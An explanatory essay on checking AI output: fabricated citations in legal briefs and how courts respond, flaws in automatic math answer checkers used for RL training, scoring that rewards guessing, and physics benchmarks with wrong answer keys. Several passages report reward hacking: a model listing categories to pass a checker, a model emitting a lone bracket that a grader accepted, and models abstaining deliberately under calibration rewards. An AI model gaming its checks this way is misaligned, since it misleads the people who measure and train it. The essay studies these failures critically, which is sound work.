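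Databases can contain errors too. Castel attached a copy of the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as a warning. UNC Law Library recounts that the two major legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then added the opinion's full text and linked its citations, which led to other fake cases. Both removed the text within days. Until then, anyone who searched either database for a sentence from *Varghese* might have found it.

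The second step is a text search, much like the quotation checker in the debate experiments described earlier. This step alone would have exposed most of the errors in *Fletcher*. The lawyer attributed 15 of her 16 fabricated quotations to real decisions, so the first step would have missed them, but a search of each decision would have shown that the quotation wasn't there.

A Delaware case shows why a reader has to do the third step. In January 2026 the lawyer Richard Rollo filed a brief he had revised with an AI tool, and the other side reported fabricated quotations in it. He filed a corrected version the next day. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found in *Leiske v. Kidd* that he had only deleted the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the cases. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, people who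 must act in someone else's interest, almost always have financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve.

*Perconti* is a real decision from 2002, so the citation passes the first step. The citation includes no quotation, so the second step has nothing to compare, and a lookup program would report no problem. But the case is about using corporate funds for personal benefit, and Will found that the supposed principle appears nowhere in it. The lawyer in *Fletcher* made a similar but more obvious mistake when she cited a decision as having reversed a penalty that it had affirmed.

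A language model could read the decision and answer the third question, but it would have the same weaknesses as any other model judge. Even a citation that passes all three steps may be useless if a later court has overturned the decision. Commercial services called citators track this, and Hicks says Free Law Project is building a free one.

### Research tools that search real cases

Some companies sell legal research tools that should make invented cases much rarer. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of real documents and a language model then writes its answer from the results. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) quotes one company that spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations and another that promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

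"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools", published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, reports the first preregistered test of such tools, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting the results. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. This was better than GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, but a lawyer who used one of the tools every day would still have met false answers regularly. The tested products are now more than two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Caution is still warranted because a model can misdescribe a real decision that the search has found.

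Charlotin compared legal tech vendors' past and present marketing and concluded that most had overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). In April 2026 a lawyer before a federal appeals court admitted to using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel for a faulty brief, according to Vaquill AI, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

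A newer test by Harvey, a legal AI company, covered whole briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or gave up points the client didn't need to concede. The cases they cited in making these mistakes were real, so looking up the citations wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### Why people don't check

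A citation can make a claim seem more plausible even if nobody checks it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant to the answer and others random. They recorded whether participants checked the citations and asked how much they trusted each answer. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

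Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but this is harder to interpret because they chose whether to check, and people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so. In the experiment with the fictional model Theta, described earlier, clickable sources did make people rely less on wrong answers. Citations may therefore help readers who open them but mislead those who don't.

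Lawyers have stronger reasons to check than participants in an experiment, but they also have colleagues to rely on. LoDuca trusted a man he had worked with for more than twenty-five years. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that Rollo gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so ignorance of the risk can't explain his failure to check. More than 200 of the firm's employees had also completed its training on AI ethics. The court spared the firm because of these safeguards and ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself.

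Time probably matters too. Looking up every case name in a brief is quick, but reading each decision closely enough to judge whether it supports the claim can take much of the time that the AI tool saved. A lawyer in a hurry might only look up the names and feel that the citations are checked. If many do this, the errors that reach the courts will increasingly be ones that a lookup can't catch, which is consistent with the change Elrod describes.

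Researchers, like lawyers, skip checks. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. Journals and the moderators who screen preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, caught only a fraction of them.

Courts have one advantage over journals because the opposing side has a motive to check citations. Opposing counsel found the errors in both *Mata* and *Leiske*, and Avianca's lawyers also reported that the few real cases they located didn't support the claims. But opponents also miss errors. An ABA Journal article that Currier (2026) quotes describes judges admonishing lawyers who failed to report fake citations in the other side's filings. In at least two cases, judges refused to award legal fees or grant relief to lawyers who hadn't raised the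 errors.

### What courts require

The main American rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, predates the technology. Under it, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are based on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'," Castel wrote, and later courts have quoted the line. Delaware has a similar rule, and Will held that lawyers can't delegate the duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

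Courts hold everyone who signs a filing responsible for its citations. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who had signed one side's filings had violated Rule 11. It sanctioned them according to their roles and released one from further penalties. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware magistrate judge also considered lawyers' roles, finding three in violation but fining only two. The judge spared a local lawyer who said he had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility.

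Courts disagree about whether AI needs its own rules. Elrod recounts that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered making everyone who files a document certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. Many commenters argued that existing rules already required accuracy, and the court dropped the idea. Other judges have imposed such conditions on individuals. Ropes & Gray records that one judge ordered a man representing himself to attach a sworn declaration to any future filing he prepared with AI. The declaration had to name the tool, mark the passages it wrote and confirm that they were accurate.

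According to Langham (2026), one law firm that had filed false quotations now requires a copy of the court's opinion to back up every quotation. Someone therefore has to obtain the decision, and a false quotation becomes easy to find. Florida's Supreme Court changed the rules for the whole state in May 2026. Anyone filing there must now verify that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. This plainly covers an invented case like *Varghese*. It covers a real case like *Perconti* only if "accurately cited" means that the case supports the claim as well as that the reference is correct.

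## Automatic answer checkers in mathematics

Many mathematics problems have one short answer that a program can compare with an answer key, whereas judging whether a court decision supports a lawyer's claim takes a careful reader. Researchers have long graded mathematics benchmarks by comparing answers with a key. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same comparison now also supplies the reward for training most open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

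### Why developers chose fixed rules

DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, popularised this kind of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a first version, R1-Zero, on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The reward added two equally weighted scores, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags. On mathematics problems, the model also had to give its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it.

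For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek decided against using a reward model, as developers do in RLHF, because it had seen reward hacking of such models in large-scale training. A reward model scores the whole response, so the way the response is written can affect the score. An answer checker checks only the final answer, so a persuasive argument for a wrong number gets no reward. It is also cheap, because nobody has to read the responses once the answer key exists. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek added reward models in a later stage of R1's training to score helpfulness and safety.

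### How a checker compares two answers

A checker extracts the final answer from the model's text and normalises it, which means removing differences in notation that don't matter, such as extra spaces. It then tests whether the result is equivalent to the answer key and returns 1 or 0. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested a program that runs up to three comparisons after normalising. It first compares the two answers character by character. If they differ, it tries to read both as numbers and accepts them if they are within 0.01% of each other. If that fails too, it uses SymPy, an algebra program, which can determine that $(1-p^2)/3$ and $(-p^2+1)/3$ are the same expression.

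A checker can miss a correct answer at any of these steps. If a model doesn't box its answer, a strict checker has nothing to compare. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

Suppose the answer key is 1/2 and a model's boxed answer is 0.5. A checker that only compares text returns 0 because the characters differ. A checker that also compares numbers returns 1 if it can read the key, but it may fail to because keys are usually in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which this fraction is `\frac{1}{2}`. When Xin converted answers between fractions and decimals, a checker that only cleans up and compares text rejected 25.4% of them.

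Suppose a problem asks for all solutions of an equation, the key is "−6, −8, −10", and the model's answer is "−10, −8, −6". The text differs, and the numerical and algebraic comparisons don't apply because neither answer is a single number or expression. The checker needs a special rule that splits both answers at the commas and ignores the order. But the same rule would wrongly accept the point (8, 6) when the key is (6, 8). Avoiding this error requires information about whether the question asked for a set or a point, and most checkers aren't given the question. Xin found that the default version of Math-Verify, a widely used checker, rejected 37.5% of correctly rewritten sets, and that the program with three comparisons returned no verdict on any of them.

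Units cause a similar problem. If the key is 18.8° and the model writes 18.8, a checker can accept the answer by deleting units before it compares. Two of the configurations Xin tested accepted every answer with an added unit, and another accepted half. But Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of two equal answers, "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A checker that deletes the units compares 3 with 180 and rejects a correct answer. It would also accept "3 minutes" when the key is "3 hours". Converting the units would require a table of units and more rules, each with its own exceptions.

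### Three audits of checkers

Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens on ordinary training problems. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected two responses to each, and had GPT-4o decide whether each response matched the answer key. To test these decisions, two people labelled 1,000 examples, and they almost always agreed with GPT-4o. The researchers then ran three popular checkers on the responses from their strongest model.

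Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was at least 99% for each checker. Recall, the share of right answers that were accepted, was lower. It averaged 0.86 for a checker that mostly compares text and 0.92 and 0.93 for two that can interpret LaTeX, which means false-negative rates of 7% to 14%. One rejected answer was $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, which equals the answer key's $C_n^4$.

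On a dataset that included physics and finance, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, so even the best of the three checkers rejected about four in ten right answers. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be harder to match. A strict checker may therefore understate the best model's lead in a comparison.

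The precision figure wouldn't apply to much harder problems, for the reason given in the opening section. If 60% of the answers are right, a checker with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.99 accepts about 1.4% of wrong answers. If the model got only 5% of the answers right and the checker's error rates stayed the same, the checker's precision would fall to about 78%.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for correct answers among those a checker had rejected. A model wrote four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, and the researchers kept the roughly 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer and that a checker called Prime Verifier had marked wrong. Two other models compared each response with the answer key, and the researchers counted it as correct only if both models accepted it. By this count, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers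 read 200 of the responses that both models had accepted and disagreed with one.

The paper's abstract mistakenly reports this as "over 38% of model-generated responses", but the researchers looked only at rejected responses. There were about a million responses in all. If Prime Verifier rightly accepted nearly all of the others, it rejected roughly 10% of the correct answers. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because some of the others must have lacked a box or been wrong. This is similar to the rates that Huang and colleagues found. The 38.5% figure still matters to anyone who reads through a model's apparent failures, since more than a third of them may be correct answers.

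The most common cause was ordinary language, as when the key was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Differences in formatting and notation came next. Some examples are debatable. Xu and colleagues list 1.3% as a correct answer where the key is 1.27%, but a teacher who had asked for two decimal places would mark it wrong.

Xin audited four configurations of three programs by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection was therefore certain to be an error, so no human or model had to label the answers.

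| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Program with three comparisons | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions, which it couldn't read |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The two Math-Verify configurations, which are the same program with different settings, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Two papers could therefore report different scores for the same model on the same problems just because their settings differed, and Xin notes that papers almost never state the configuration. Both configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop followed.

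These percentages aren't error rates on real answers, because models don't write all these variants equally often. The checkers' scores are also not fully comparable, because Xin describes the inputs as identical but scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it claims to handle. For example, the text normaliser rejected every rewritten set, but those rejections didn't count against its 95.2%. Xin also concludes that spaces and punctuation are the main problem, since they caused 93% of the failures under Math-Verify's default settings. But half of the test cases were such changes, and Math-Verify rejected them about as often as it rejected rewritten sets (37.2% and 37.5%). The practical advice still holds, because deleting a final full stop is much easier than writing code to handle sets.

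Xin also tried wrong answers that were off by one. Three of the configurations rejected all of them. The program with three comparisons rejected them all when the key was below 10,000 but accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more, because a difference of 1 is then at most 0.01% of the key. For a counting problem with the answer 12,000, it would accept 12,001. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports the same kind of error in a checker for scientific computing tasks. That checker accepted only three of 800 invalid outputs, but two were circuit values one unit away from the reference.

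Tightening the tolerance would create other errors. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, two people work together on a job that would take them 12 and 14 days alone. The exact answer is 84/13 days, or about 6.4615, but the key is rounded to 6.46, a difference of about 0.024%. A checker with a tolerance of 0.01% would therefore reject an answer more accurate than its key, yet still accept 12,001 when the key is 12,000. No single tolerance handles both cases correctly. A better rule would compare whole numbers exactly and allow for rounding only when the key is rounded.

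The audits found different errors because they examined different material. Xin's method needs few resources and its verdicts are certain, but it can only find problems with rewrites that someone thought of. Xu and colleagues' method finds problems with whatever real models write, but it relies on two model judges. Xin's method can't reveal errors in the answer key because it assumes the key is correct. Xu and colleagues' judges found three questions with wrong keys, although their task was only to compare answers with the key.

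### Sending rejected answers to a small model

Replacing the checker with a model judge would be risky. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. But a model can recognise without a special rule that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. Both research groups therefore kept the checker and used a small model to recheck only the answers the checker rejected.

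| | Huang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Second grader | General reasoning model, 1.5 billion parameters | TinyV, 1.5 billion parameters, trained for this task |
| Average score after training with the checker alone | 55.0% | 51.8% and 57.2% (two models) |
| Average score after training with both graders | 57.3% | 54.5% and 60.0% |
| Extra training time | 25.7% | 6% |

TinyV probably takes less compute because it only outputs "True" or "False", while Huang and colleagues' grader writes out its reasoning first. Xu and colleagues also built a version of TinyV that reasons before it decides. It gave similar results, but training took 54 hours instead of 19.

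The gains of two to three points are less consistent than they look, because most of TinyV's come from one of its four benchmarks. Xu and colleagues built that benchmark themselves from 250 questions on which Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer. On it, the model with the lower starting score improved from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the same model gained an average of only 0.2 points, and the other model gained 1.6. The researchers graded those three with Prime Verifier, which may have missed some of the improvement because it would still reject correct answers in unfamiliar forms.

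The second opinion also lets in some wrong answers. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of Huang and colleagues' four datasets, only 52% of the rejected answers that their small model then accepted were right. Adding the model raised recall from 0.88 to 0.90 but lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.95, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%. On the easier datasets, precision stayed at about 0.99. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's false-positive rate.

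A model judge can also accept responses that contain no answer. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a test of its answer grader on constructed cases, including wrong answers that were off by one. The grader made three mistakes, all on blank answers. The researchers' software fixes this with a rule that rejects blanks before they reach the model. But Huang and colleagues found that a grader they had fine-tuned for the job would accept a single opening bracket, and the model in training learned to produce one.

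It therefore makes sense to fix the rules first, starting with how they treat full stops and spaces, and to use a model only for cases that rules can't handle. The model may then add only a modest gain. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker that graded far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a checker that matched answers perfectly would check only the final answer. A student can simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and get the correct answer, 1/4. The checker would give this full marks, although the method fails on almost any other fraction. On a yes-or-no question, even worthless reasoning leads to the right answer about half the time.

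Gupta and Joshi observe that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but a true positive if the designer only wants the answer. Someone who needs a single number may not care how a model got it. Flawed steps matter more in training, because the reward makes the whole response more probable, including those steps.

In one of the surveyed studies, models had to find a general rule that sorted examples into categories, but the checker tested only whether the examples ended up in the right ones. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model, after training, listed each example's category instead of finding a rule. These answers passed the checker but couldn't be used to classify new examples. A stricter checker closed this loophole because the rule was part of the output and a program could test it. The steps in an ordinary mathematics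 solution are written in prose, so checking them takes a proof assistant or a grader that reads each one.

### Why 0/1 scoring rewards a guess

A guess scores better on average than "I don't know" when only right answers earn points. Kalai and colleagues argue that models will keep guessing when uncertain as long as the main benchmarks score answers this way.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first guesses and gets 8 right, while the second always answers "I don't know". The first scores 68 and the second scores 60, so the first ranks higher on a leaderboard even though it gave 32 wrong answers and the second gave none.

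The same thing happens in training. If a model tries a question eight times, saying "I don't know" seven times and guessing correctly once, the method described in the opening section gives the guess about +2.65 and each "I don't know" about −0.38. Training then makes the model more likely to guess on that question. A wrong guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and if all eight attempts fail, every answer gets zero.

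Many benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the multiple-choice tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA have no "I don't know" option. WildBench, which uses a ten-point scale, gives some credit for uncertainty, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" should score lower than a fair answer with minor invented details.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the instructions. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its average score from answering is

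$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.5$ the penalty is 1 point, and with $t = 0.9$ it is 9. For $t = 0.75$ the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3. At that threshold, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. Setting $t = 0$ brings back ordinary scoring.

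In the example with 100 questions, a threshold of 0.5 would leave the honest model at 60 points and cut the guesser to 36. The honest model scores higher at any threshold above 0.2, the share of guesses that were right. A benchmark's ranking can therefore depend on a threshold that someone has to choose, and the right choice differs between, say, brainstorming and medical advice. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold openly, which most earlier proposals for penalties didn't do. They also want the penalties added to established benchmarks, which would otherwise keep rewarding guesses.

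The proposal works best if a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and for many models it doesn't. *CalibraRL* (2026) measured a model's confidence on questions it answered with the help of retrieved documents. Its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of about 32 percentage points, and it was more than 80% confident in many of its wrong answers. Such a model would still give wrong answers at a confidence threshold of 0.75, although the penalty would lower its score. The model also said "I don't know" to some questions that it usually got right when it tried. The paper therefore suggests adjusting the reward for abstaining according to how well the model can answer each question.

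Rewards for confidence can also backfire. If a score depended only on how well a model's stated confidence matched the result, the model could get full marks by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this kind of reward hacking in small models. With two reward formulas that allowed it, accuracy fell in all but one case, and the models mostly used abstention as their way of being wrong. Formulas that never give a higher reward for a wrong answer than for a right one generally reduced abstention. Kalai and colleagues' penalty meets this condition because a deliberately wrong answer always scores below zero. But a model that starts out mostly wrong could still learn to say "I don't know" to every question before it learns to solve any.

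A penalty for wrong answers also makes the checker's own mistakes do more damage to a model's score. Under 0/1 scoring, a model loses one point when the checker rejects a right answer. At a threshold of 0.9 it loses ten, because it gets −9 instead of +1. The text-based checker in Huang and colleagues' audit recognised 86% of correct answers. With that checker, a model that was always right would average 0.86 − 0.14 × 9, or −0.4, so it would do better by claiming not to know. Anyone who wants to penalise wrong answers this heavily needs to fix the checker's false negatives first.

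## Physics calculations where the answer key was wrong

The audits in the previous section mainly tested whether a program could recognise an answer that matched the key. If the key is wrong, even a program that compares answers perfectly will reject the right one. In 2026 two groups of physicists re-examined answers that the best AI models had supposedly got wrong, and both found that most of the mistakes were in the benchmark.

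### Fifty unpublished calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 calculations from current theoretical physics whose answers had not been published. Some contributors took a result from their research notes. More often, they changed a problem from one of their own recent papers so that the old answer no longer applied, then solved the new version. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI.

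One problem asks for a single number, the Page time of a certain kind of black hole, which is roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. A published paper does a similar calculation in five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem is set in four dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care near points where they break down. This took Suvrat Raju, a co-author of that paper, about a day.

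Many physics calculations end in a formula, and checkers often fail to recognise a formula written in another form. The team put numbers into the questions, because asking a model judge to compare formulas would have added a new source of error. For example, one contributor asked for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. The final version specifies the axion's speed and the material's properties, and asks for the rate at two masses. Such numbers are very hard to guess, but the grading still doesn't check the reasoning behind them.

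Five AI agents (language models that could run code and search the web) tried each problem once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, while the other three solved between 21 and 34. The problem Astra missed asks for a differential equation that produces a plotted curve. The contributor's solution uses fractional derivatives and a term that depends on the curve's earlier values, which stretches the usual meaning of "differential equation". No agent solved the problem, and Chandra and colleagues admit that it might seem unfair.

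### How rejected answers turned out to be right

Astra's score was lower at first. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes Raju as saying that it started "in the late eighties". That percentage means 43 or 44 accepted answers out of 50, so the team must have changed its verdict on five or six problems.

In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports that the team showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The team went back to the experts who had supplied them, and they found subtle errors in their own calculations. Their corrected answers matched Astra's. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Kagan-Kans that one of the wrong answers was his.

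The team used Astra's objections only to decide where to look, and the experts settled each case by finding the error themselves. Tabarrok therefore goes too far in concluding that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts.

A model's objection is weak evidence on its own. In November 2026 a post on X said that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of these were the AI's own errors and that experts spotted them quickly. For example, the model objected to a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. He also found that the model's proposed correction relied too much on one calibration that the field generally avoids.

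Astra's objections were stronger than those in the astrophysics project because it had worked out its answers before it saw the key. Two separate calculations had given different numbers, so if the question was clear, at least one had to be wrong. The astrophysics project asked a model to find fault with finished papers, and some of the claims it attacked were matters of interpretation. Karch now sends Astra one of his old papers a day, and for nearly every one "it has something to say". He evidently finds this useful, but if a model objects to almost every paper, an objection alone is weak evidence that a paper is wrong.

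### Why better models expose more errors in the key

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its key is wrong on 3% of them. The table compares a model that answers 98% of the questions correctly with one that answers 60% correctly, assuming that each model is as accurate on the questions where the key is wrong as on the rest.

| | Right on 98% | Right on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Key right, model wrong | 19.4 | 388 |
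| Key wrong, model right | 29.4 | 18 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 0.6 | 12 |
| All answers that the key rejects | 49.4 | 418 |
| Share of rejected answers that are right | 60% | 4% |

About 49 of the better model's answers don't match the key, and about 29 of those are right. The weaker model has 418 answers that don't match it, and only 18 of them are right, so someone who reads through those could reasonably assume that the key is fine.

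If $k$ is the share of questions with a wrong key and $m$ is the share that the model gets right, the share of rejected answers that are right is

$$\frac{km}{km + (1-m)}$$

The first term in the denominator counts right answers rejected because the key is wrong, and the second counts the model's wrong answers. The share exceeds one half when $m$ is above $1/(1+k)$, or about 97.1% in this example. A rejected answer is therefore more likely right than wrong once the model's error rate is slightly lower than the key's.

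Real errors aren't this evenly spread, because questions that an expert gets wrong are often hard for a model too. If the 98% model correctly answered only half of the 30 questions with wrong keys, the key would reject 35 of its answers, and 15 of those (43%) would be right. This is still far above the weaker model's 4%.

Errors in the key also limit what a score can show. In the example, a perfect model would score 97%. A model could score higher only by giving some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because the key had leaked into its training data.

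### Audits of other benchmarks

Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physics faculty and graduate researchers audit six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). The reviewers mostly looked at questions that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had apparently failed. They recorded a benchmark error if the key was wrong or the question was ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They recorded a grader error if the question and key were sound but the grader had rejected a sound answer. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of academic questions written by experts.

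| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | not available | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not available | 2 |

Only 19 of the 308 errors were the model's.

A benchmark error can be in the question rather than the answer key. One CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a model magnet on a small lattice, with every interaction strength set to 1. Physicists write these interactions with either Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large, and the question originally didn't specify which to use. Each interaction multiplies two of them, so otherwise correct solutions that use different conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The reviewer fixed the question by writing out the energy formula in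 full.

The model's errors could be as consistent as its correct answers. One HLE-Physics question asks for the sum of three symmetry factors, which count the ways of rearranging a diagram without changing it. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but each time it added their reciprocals and reported about 0.09 instead of the correct sum, 192. Treating the four matching answers as proof that the answer key was wrong would have introduced an error into the key.

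After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. This rise is less informative than it looks because the reviewers checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, and they removed 86 of the benchmark's 202 questions as flawed. Removing 86 questions that earned no points would by itself raise the score from 47.3% to about 82%. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the removed questions and was marked wrong only because the answer key was wrong. That is a good reason to remove them, but it depends on the reviewers' judgement of each question, which the higher score does not further support.

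On CritPt, the reviewers checked 56 of the 70 questions regardless of how the model had answered, which avoids this problem. They didn't have the official key, so they worked out their own. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 32.3% on the full set, and it scored 82.6% on the 56 questions before anyone repaired their wording. The key, the grading procedure and the set of questions had all changed, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the higher score. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored no better than 32% on the original version. A benchmark's faults can hide a better model's progress if they hold scores down.

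The problem also occurs outside physics. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. At that rate, by the formula above, if a model is right on 60% of the questions, 31% of its rejected answers would be right. If it is right on 98%, the share would be 94%. They also cite HLE-Verified, a 2026 revision of the exam, which reports that scores rose substantially after experts corrected it.

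### Revising a key without favouring the challenger

If reviewers look only at one model's failures, their corrections can raise that model's score but never lower it, because they won't notice a wrong key that the model matched. In the Page time problem, two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. If the expert had made the same mistake, those agents' answers would have matched the key and Astra's would have been marked wrong. Astra's objection might then have exposed the error, but if Astra had made the mistake too, probably nobody would have rechecked the key.

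Reviewing one model's failures can also distort comparisons between models. HLE-Physics questions whose flaws hurt other models but not GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.25 points to 3 after the audit. It may be the better model, but the way the reviewers chose questions would have favored it either way. In TheoPhysEval, no other agent solved any problem that Astra missed when it had web access. This could reflect Astra's ability, the attention the team paid to its objections, or both.

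A fairer review would include a random sample of questions on which the challenger's answer matched the key, and questions on which other models disagreed with the key. A second expert should solve each question before seeing the key or any model's answer, so that a fluent argument can't sway them. The benchmark's developers should then regrade every model with the new key and publish both sets of scores.

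Fixing an ambiguous question is better than changing the key to accept more answers. After their final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two questions hadn't fully specified their conventions, so they accepted the choices the agents had made. This was fair to those five agents, but the key might reject another valid choice by a later agent. Adding the missing convention to the question avoids this problem, though it requires running every model again.

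### Grading without a key

There is no answer key for a problem nobody has solved, and a key is of limited use for grading proofs, because two valid proofs may look nothing alike. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, compares several ways of grading such work.

First Proof uses mathematical problems from its contributors' own research. The contributors have proved the results but never published the proofs, so every problem is known to be solvable. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions. Two or three referees read each submission in a double-blind process like a journal's. They also judged novelty, exposition and citations, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof.

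Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Different systems may have passed on different problems, so any one system may not have solved all seven. Referees can find a gap in an argument that happens to reach a true conclusion, which comparing final answers can't do. But they can also miss a gap, their standards vary, and experts have to repeat the work for every new system.

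FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 unsolved problems, each with its own program for checking solutions. This method works when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The solutions in this benchmark are objects such as graphs, polynomials or algorithms, which a program can test without knowing the answer in advance. Most open problems don't fit this format because they require a proof of a general statement.

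Even for problems that do fit, acceptance doesn't always prove that an answer is correct, because the benchmark allows programs that provide only strong numerical evidence. For example, $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ is within a trillionth of a whole number but isn't one, so a program that checked only twelve decimal places would wrongly conclude that it is.

The programs can also reject correct solutions. In July 2026 the benchmark's developers withdrew two problems because the programs "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". A model may also fail because the required object does not exist. The developers estimate that 10–40% of the 50 problems (5 to 20) are unsolvable in the required form. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark avoids this difficulty by letting a model prove either a conjecture or its negation in Lean.

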